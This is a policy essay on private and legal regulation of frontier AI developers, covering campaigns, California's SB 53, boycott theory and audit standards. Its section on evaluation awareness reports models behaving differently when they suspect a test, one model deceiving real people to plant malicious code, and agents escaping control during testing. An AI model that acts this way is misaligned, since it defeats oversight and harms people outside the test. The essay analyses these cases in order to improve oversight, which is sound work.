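The campaign against Google relied on a promise that no court could enforce. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google and other developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover testing models for severe risks and being open about the results. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. According to a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, a Google product head explained that the company considered the release "experimental". A Google spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company had tested the model beforehand and that a report was "forthcoming".

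Google published a report in April. PauseAI later held its biggest protest up to that point, outside Google DeepMind's London office (*The Google DeepMind Protest*), and its members emailed their MPs. In August, PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its word (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Because the report was already out, the letter was mainly about future models, and the signatories wanted a definite timetable for publishing safety evaluations.

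Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. But it had given the institute access only after releasing the model. The commitments were open to interpretation on this point, because Google had promised to consider outside evaluators' results "as appropriate". PauseAI thought Google had plainly broken its commitments. Google could reply that it had tested the model and published the results, though late.

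Google later gave the institute access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, before releasing it. *One year of PauseAI UK* gives the letter part of the credit. This is plausible, since the letter had criticised the lack of such access and a company based in London has reason to care what Parliament thinks. But Google already worked with the institute and might have given it access anyway. Early access also remains voluntary for all developers. In 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

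### The Midas Project and SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises legally binding. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. They choose most of its contents, so a campaigner who wants to prove a violation can compare the framework with another of the company's own documents.

In February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model that it treated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a small non-profit that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

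OpenAI answered that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. Its tests suggested that this model could not, but it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already had the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the framework and did not find it ambiguous.

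OpenAI may have originally intended its framework to be read this way. But it explained that reading in the report it released with the model, which was too late for anyone relying on the framework. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework, so OpenAI could easily have clarified the wording before the release.

In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published a new framework that assigns each model one of three risk tiers in each of four categories, including loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing tiers for any of them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied and that its older framework remained the foundation of its safety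 work. According to the Midas Project, the older framework doesn't assess loss of control. This complaint is stronger than the first because it depends much less on interpretation. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but it has not said so.

Even if California agreed with the Midas Project, the maximum penalty would be $1m per violation, or $3m for three. A company that saved $200m by skipping a precaution in its framework would gain from breaking the law even if it always got caught. The law therefore deters companies mainly through the threat of embarrassment, unless a violation leads to more serious consequences.

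California has not announced any penalty over either complaint. In February the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and it acted only after the attack on Hugging Face. It subpoenaed OpenAI in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in November under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. Like the Midas Project, the state accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies. It also says OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards.

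The state could find out much more than the Midas Project, which had to work from what OpenAI chose to publish. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attorney general says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. He also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by withholding details. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office and that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem every major developer has found. The state wants a court order to stop the risky testing, which would go well beyond what SB 53 requires.

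In August, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Its suggestions included independent audits and controls for shutting models down. The timing suggests that the attack did more to change OpenAI's position than months of complaints.

### Warnings from inside Anthropic

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Two senior colleagues who stayed at the company then issued their own warnings, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment research, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, but stressed that the risk from current models was low.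 Samuel Marks, who leads its work on overseeing advanced models, said commercial pressure was one reason developers kept going.

These warnings are harder to dismiss than an outsider's, because the researchers know the technology and have much to lose by criticising their employer. They also came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But Coxon did not accuse Anthropic of breaking any particular promise, so the company had no specific charge to answer. It said it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry and had always been open about the risks. It added that it would support a lawful, verifiable way for developers to coordinate the pace of their releases.

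The British politician Darren Jones responded to the resignation by calling for an international treaty on superintelligence. That same month, Anthropic decided to admit outside evaluators, but it had been calling for such checks since June. Nobody has shown that the resignation changed Anthropic's plans, and it may have affected politicians more than the company.

### Citing a promise or asking for a pause

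PauseAI's main goal is a worldwide pause on AI development, supervised by an international agency, but no government or developer has agreed to one. Sixty parliamentarians signed its letter asking Google to keep a promise, and the letter may have helped the AI Security Institute see a model earlier. Many politicians who would never call for a pause will sign a letter asking a company to keep a promise. The company also finds such a letter harder to ignore, because it can't call the demand unreasonable without disowning its promise.

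However, this comparison is biased towards modest demands. Google gives up almost nothing by publishing a report on time, but it could lose the race by pausing. If advanced AI is as dangerous as Hubinger thinks, a hundred reports published on time would matter less than a small increase in the chance of an effective pause. Leading developers have also moved closer to PauseAI's position. In September, Altman called for government help in coordinating a treaty with China to slow AI development. OpenAI could accept an agreed slowdown much more easily than pausing alone, since its rivals would have to slow down too. Campaigners may have made the idea more respectable, but the summer's accidents probably had a larger effect.

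Campaigns that rely on promises also give companies a reason to promise less. No campaign stopped the leading developers from retreating from their pledges to pause. SB 53 requires the largest developers to have a safety framework, but a careful lawyer can draft one that is almost impossible to break. The concessions over OpenAI's restructuring have lasted better, because OpenAI can't rewrite them without risking legal action by two states.

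### Choosing targets, and companies that push back

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit. PauseAI chose Google DeepMind even though Meta and xAI had arguably done worse at publishing safety results, because DeepMind is based in London and the signatories were British politicians. Campaigners target developers they can influence, so a developer with a good reputation and many public promises attracts more criticism than one with neither. A Chinese developer that ignores Western opinion may attract almost no criticism.

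Companies also ask who pays for the campaigns. During its court battle with Musk in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed several non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. It said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them, and both groups denied taking his money. The question was fair, because Musk owns a competitor and would benefit if OpenAI's restructuring failed. But according to the groups, OpenAI also demanded their communications about the restructuring and, in Encode's case, about SB 53. Those requests had little to do with funding, and the groups saw the subpoenas as intimidation.

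A company like OpenAI can issue a subpoena at little expense, but a group with a handful of staff may have to spend weeks responding and hire a lawyer. Being subpoenaed did not silence Encode or the Midas Project, which both publicly accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 a few months later. The subpoenas may have had more effect on groups that had not yet spoken up.

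## The conditions a private regulatory market needs

Private regulators depend on others to act on their findings. A developer that fails an audit faces no consequences if its customers and insurers carry on as before. Customers and insurers will only act together if they agree on what counts as a failure, so a private regulatory market needs standards that are clear, enforceable and commonly understood.

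The most precise account of why comes from a general theory of law. In *What is Law?*, Hadfield and Weingast (2012) ask how people could keep order, as medieval merchants did, without a government to punish wrongdoers. Gillian Hadfield later co-wrote the proposal for regulatory markets, and Barry Weingast is a political scientist at Stanford.

### How scattered parties can punish a wrong

In their model, one seller supplies two buyers, who pay in advance. From time to time the seller can cheat a buyer and save the cost of delivering what it promised. No court can make it pay, so the buyers' only recourse is to refuse to deal with it for a while.

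Suppose the price is $100, an honest delivery costs the seller $55, and a dollar next year is worth 90 cents today. Cheating one buyer saves the seller $55. If only that buyer stays away the following year, the seller loses $45 of profit, worth $40.50 today, so cheating pays. If both stay away, it loses $81 and would have done better to be honest. For a price P, a delivery cost c and a discount factor δ (0.9 here), one boycotter is too few and two are enough when

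δP / (1 + δ) < c < 2δP / (1 + 2δ).

In the example, that means any delivery cost between about $47 and $64.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, a buyer joins a boycott over another buyer's bad delivery to show the seller that the two will act together next time, when the first buyer might be the victim. The model doesn't assume that buyers care about justice or about each other. Suppose a good delivery is worth $150 to each buyer, and the seller has a chance to cheat each buyer in 10% of years. If nothing deters the seller, a buyer still gains an average of $35 a year. Joining the boycott means giving up that $35 for one year. If the boycott ends the cheating, the buyer saves an average of $15 in every later year, and those savings together are worth $135 today.

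Buyers disagree about what counts as cheating. One may consider a delivery two days late a breach of contract, while another hardly notices. Each judges by what Hadfield and Weingast call an idiosyncratic logic, which depends on the buyer's business and which outsiders can't reproduce. To act together, the buyers need a third party, such as a guild or a council of elders, to supply a "common logic" that classifies every delivery as wrongful or not.

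The common logic doesn't have to match either buyer's own judgement perfectly. With the numbers above, the second buyer will join a boycott if at least 26% of the deliveries it considers wrongful are also wrongful under the common logic. The buyer who starts the boycott needs a closer match, because it boycotts for two years, the first of them alone. It needs at least 55% even if it is certain that the other buyer will follow, and at least 68% if it thinks the chance of the other following is 80%.

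Ambiguity weakens a boycott because it makes the buyers' behaviour less informative to each other. When the standard is clear and one buyer fails to join a boycott, the other concludes that the standard no longer suits its partner, and gives up too. Both keep boycotting because they fear causing this collapse. When the standard is vague, the absent buyer may have read it differently, so the other can infer little from its absence and the threat of collapse weakens. Hadfield and Weingast prove only that a clear standard with a single right answer is sufficient to sustain the boycott. They suspect that punishment could survive some ambiguity, but that the limits are sharp.

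Their buyers also have an easier task than anyone judging an AI developer, because they can see every delivery and read the standard for free.

### An insurer, a buyer and a campaign group

Suppose a developer releases a model without taking the $200m precaution from the worked example. Its insurer could add $80m to the premium. A bank and other large customers could withhold orders that would have earned the developer $90m, and a campaign group could cost it another $40m by making it harder to hire good researchers. Together these would cost the developer $210m, which is more than the precaution. Any two of them would cost at most $170m, so the developer would still save money by skipping it.

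Left to themselves, the three would probably judge the release differently. The insurer would ask how likely the model was to lead to a claim, the bank would ask whether it might leak customers' data, and the campaign group would check whether the developer had broken any promises. If only the campaign group objected, the developer would have no reason to change its plans.

When people disputed whether OpenAI had broken its own safety framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, customers and insurers could not turn to any authority to find out who was right.

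A better standard might forbid the release of any model with a given level of hacking ability until a named outside team had tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Insurers, certifiers and campaigners could then all check whether the team had finished and what it had found. An insurer could impose its own penalty without sharing the campaigners' ideals or their estimate of the danger. The standard would also be enforceable, unlike a promise to develop AI responsibly, because somebody could establish that the developer had broken it.

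Hadfield and Weingast argue that a standard will attract other parties only if it is clear and they believe it is neutral, so a buyer can't attract them simply by announcing a standard that it controls. AIUC controls its own standard, which gives a rival insurer good reason to hesitate before relying on it.

The standard must also be stable, because buyers pay now for protection over many years. A seller needs the rules to stay the same only until one delivery has been made and judged. AIUC's quarterly revisions keep its standard up to date with the technology but make it somewhat less stable. In the model, a standard can drift a little as long as nobody expects it to stop suiting them soon.

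A more troubling implication of the model is that the common logic has to protect only those whose help the boycott needs. Hadfield and Weingast imagine a third buyer, a peasant, whose participation is unnecessary. The other two, members of an elite, could then maintain a workable standard under which cheating a peasant is not wrongful. Insurers and corporate customers could similarly agree on a clear standard for AI that protected their own money and data and did nothing for strangers. People who might die in an attack planned with an AI model's help usually can't join a boycott, because they have no contract with the developer to cancel.

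### What the standards of late 2026 let an auditor check

Four documents come closest to a common standard for AI, and they are mostly about how a company organises its work.

| Document | Legal effect | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Voluntary, but outside bodies can certify compliance | Whether a company has a working management system for AI, including policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits |
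| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary, with no official certificate | Whether a company's practices cover the framework's four functions, which are to govern, map, measure and manage risk |
| EN 18286 (2026) | Following it earns a presumption of compliance with part of the EU's AI Act | Whether a provider of high-risk AI has a suitable quality management system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) | Voluntary, with no such presumption | Whether a developer has assigned responsibility for serious risks and follows its own safety framework |

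An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a buyer some assurance that a company assesses its risks and reviews its own work. But the company can leave out any of the standard's suggested controls if it justifies doing so, and the standard does not limit how dangerous a model may be. Two certified companies could therefore reach opposite decisions about releasing the same model. The NIST framework is looser still, because it has no pass mark. It helps a company that wants to manage risk well, but an insurer would have to set its own pass mark before it could refuse a client for failing to meet the framework.

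The EU has tried hardest to give standards legal force. The European Commission asks the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a "harmonised" standard and cites it in the EU's official journal. Authorities then presume that a company following the standard complies with the requirements it covers. This suits a private market because buyers, insurers and the government can all refer to the same document.

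According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission asked in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or law enforcement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Their delay was one reason for the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

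The first of the harmonised standards, EN 18286, took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a clearer way to show compliance with Article 17 of the AI Act. The standard applies to every sector (StandICT.eu, *Artificial intelligence*), which limits how specific it can be. An auditor can check whether the maker of a hiring tool has procedures for testing it, but a standard that also applies to power stations is unlikely to specify how many good candidates the tool may wrongly reject. More specific standards are still in preparation.

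Standards for frontier models are further behind. As of October 2026, the European Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It pointed developers to the code of practice instead.

DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from the European Commission's digital department, shows how much room the code leaves for interpretation. Under one of its commitments, a developer must decide who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and providing assurance about serious risks. It must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". An auditor can check who has been named and perhaps what their budgets are, but two competent auditors could easily disagree about whether the culture is healthy. The report found that the allocation of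 responsibilities most needed clarification, and it includes a detailed checklist for this. Such a checklist would help outsiders reach the same answer, but a company could complete it and still release a dangerous model.

In November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for a more open drafting process. Hadfield and Weingast's model gives a practical reason for this openness. People are more willing to act on a standard if they could raise their concerns with its drafters, because they can expect it to cover more of the wrongs they care about.

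### Should the standard or the market come first?

Gregory Allen thinks a market forms around an existing standard, which would mean governments should pay for standards now. Abraham and Sharkey expect AI insurance to develop as cyber insurance did. If they are right, governments could do harm by setting a standard before anybody knows what works.

Past experience mostly supports letting the market start before standards are set. Fire codes and cyber insurers' demand for multi-factor authentication both came after years of claims. The EU tried to set standards first for high-risk AI, and delayed the law while it waited for them.

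Hadfield and Weingast do not model how a standard emerges, but they suspect that when several institutions offer one, people will choose the clearest. That would support the optimists. Their figures for the two buyers support the opposite view, because starting a boycott takes a much closer match than joining one. An insurer that was first to enforce a new AI standard would lose clients to less demanding rivals until the rest of the market followed, a problem that cyber insurers also faced.

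How a standard can be written depends on the kind of loss. AI customer-service agents will make plenty of small, survivable mistakes, and insurers can build a standard from the claims. A catastrophe that hasn't happened yet provides no claims to learn from, so someone has to write the standard for frontier models on thin evidence and correct it later. A government or an industry body will probably have to begin, since no company gains much from going first. The standard need not be complete. In the example, buyers would join in punishing violations even if the standard caught only about a quarter of what worried them.

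### Comparing the other conditions

A good standard achieves little if developers don't have to meet it or if nobody can tell whether they have. The table compares the cases against six further conditions.

| Condition | A case where it held, and the effect | A case where it failed, and the effect | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability or another source of demand | Nuclear plant owners legally need clean-up cover, and its only seller insures only INPO members, so they accept INPO's inspections | Developers can ignore safety grades, and none ran the human uplift trial that the Future of Life Institute wanted for its main model | Yes, though the demand need not come from liability |
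| Inside information | ANI's engineers inspect reactors, and their ratings track the government's | Cyber insurers relied on questionnaires and renewed policies without noticing wrong answers | Yes for frontier developers, less so for finished products |
| Independence | Gujarat's reformed audits cut false passes by 80% | Auditors whom Gujarat's factories chose and paid reported 7% of plants over the limit, when the true figure was 59% | Yes where strangers bear the harm |
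| Measurable outcomes | Munich Re pays when a system misses a promised score, so vendors know what to improve | Ten accident-free years barely distinguish a strict regulator of frontier AI from a lenient one, so the lenient one can survive | Yes if regulators compete for clients |
| Enough capital | The nuclear pool had money ready for the neighbours of Three Mile Island within days | OpenAI's reported cover of at most $300m gives insurers almost no reason to prevent a catastrophe | Only for insurers that regulate through price |
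| A government able to withdraw a licence | A utility that had ignored INPO lost its leaders after INPO went to its board and the regulator | The SEC approved credit rating agencies without supervising them, and inflated ratings lasted until the crisis of 2008 | Yes for catastrophic risks |

American nuclear power comes closest to meeting all the conditions, but INPO was founded more than 20 years after Congress made nuclear insurance compulsory. The verdicts in the last column are judgements based on a handful of cases, and in most of them several conditions changed at once.

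Liability is the most familiar source of demand for private regulation, but customers can also create demand, as AIUC hopes they will. Customers have little reason to pay for precautions that protect strangers, however, so developers need the pressure of liability or a legal duty to take them. California's SB 813 will test how much demand for verifiers exists without a legal duty or a liability shield.

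### What outsiders get to see

Outsiders can crash-test a car or question a chatbot without its maker's help. But testing from outside would not have given any warning of the attack on Hugging Face, so a regulator of frontier developers needs to see what happens inside those companies.

Evaluators currently see what developers choose to show them. METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could carry out AI research. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member, and ten business days to test the model. This is much more information than a cyber insurer gets from a form, but much less than ANI's engineers get from walking around a reactor.

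This kind of access can also lapse. Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026).

An evaluator's independence depends on more than who pays it. METR worked on Mythos 5.1 and its successor, 5.2, without payment, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause a disaster by acting against its wishes. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not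 change. The public can check that for a published review, but would not necessarily hear about one that Anthropic had vetoed. The reviewers expected better terms in future because Anthropic had since announced wider access for evaluators.

When a product harms people other than its buyers, the buyers have less reason to keep a tester honest than they did with Underwriters Laboratories. A private regulatory market therefore needs safeguards like those that worked together in Gujarat.

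### Models that know they are in a test

Frontier AI differs most from the older cases in measurement. A regulator can't wait to count catastrophes, so it has to rely on tests of how a model behaves, and these assume that the model will behave the same way in use. That assumption may fail if the model can detect that it is being tested, a problem that auditors checking smokestacks in Gujarat didn't face.

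In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems were weakening. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure also appears in 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

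Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests to certify a model, and the model suspects it is being tested in 960 of them. Suppose also that it never misbehaves when it is suspicious and misbehaves 5% of the time when it isn't. The auditor should expect two failures and might report a failure rate of 0.2%. In ordinary use, if the model suspected nothing, the rate would be 5%, which is 25 times as high. The auditor would also have a 13% chance of seeing no failures at all. Running more tests of the same kind would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be too low for ordinary use.

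The example assumes the worst case, that Mythos 5.2 behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. The 96% figure doesn't show this, since a model can consider that it is in a test and still do what it would have done anyway.

Anthropic's own analysis comes closer to that question. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, draws on the company's published results for Mythos 5.2. Investigators with tools for reading the model's internal states examined transcripts of its behaviour in tests, and a judge then scored how far its awareness of being tested had affected what it did. The judge's scores indicated that this awareness had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The post points out that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the choices became safer or by how much. An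 auditor would need to know both to correct the test results.

Even the experts who run such tests disagree about how to interpret the results. Anthropic and AISI both found that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that its models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

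Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model believes the test is simulated. During an AISI evaluation in July, Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software by deceiving real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other developers, and advise evaluators to count it as important evidence even when a model believes that nothing is real.

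A regulator could therefore be more confident in refusing a certificate after a bad result than in granting one after a good result. Tests of ability have a similar weakness. In June, METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Without such a limit, a certifier can't vouch that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

Certificates could rely more on limits that don't depend on a model's good behaviour, such as a block on internet access during training or a cap on the refunds it can issue. An auditor can check these limits directly. But they suit AI agents with narrow jobs better than frontier models, which are useful partly because their owners let them do so much.

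Unreliable tests do the most damage where regulators compete for clients, because such tests make it harder to detect when a regulator is being lenient. The damage is smaller with a single inspectorate like INPO, which doesn't win clients by being easy on them. It can judge a company's practices and press for improvement without claiming to know the odds of an accident. This is a reason to prefer a mutual or assigned assessors to an open market for frontier AI, at least until tests become more reliable.

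### Money and the power to revoke

Insurers need a great deal of capital to regulate frontier developers through price. In the worked example, the precaution paid for itself only once somebody had $40bn at stake. Other private regulators need far less. INPO does not pay for meltdowns, and a red-teaming company needs good staff more than reserves. Capital therefore helps a private regulatory market but isn't essential to it, although victims of a disaster will want someone to be able to pay them.

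A government may not be essential either, because the buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model deter cheating without one. Underwriters Laboratories became a trusted tester without a government licence, and a market in certificates for customer-service agents may work the same way.

The model's conclusion does not extend to catastrophes. In the model, buyers put up with a bad delivery and punish the seller the next year, so the seller behaves well to keep their future business. A developer close to bankruptcy, or one that expects to win the race for advanced AI within months, may care much less about next year. The victims of a catastrophe also can't wait for the market to respond, and most of them were never part of that market.

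A government can act for those people only if it can stop a developer, or remove a lenient verifier, before the harm occurs.
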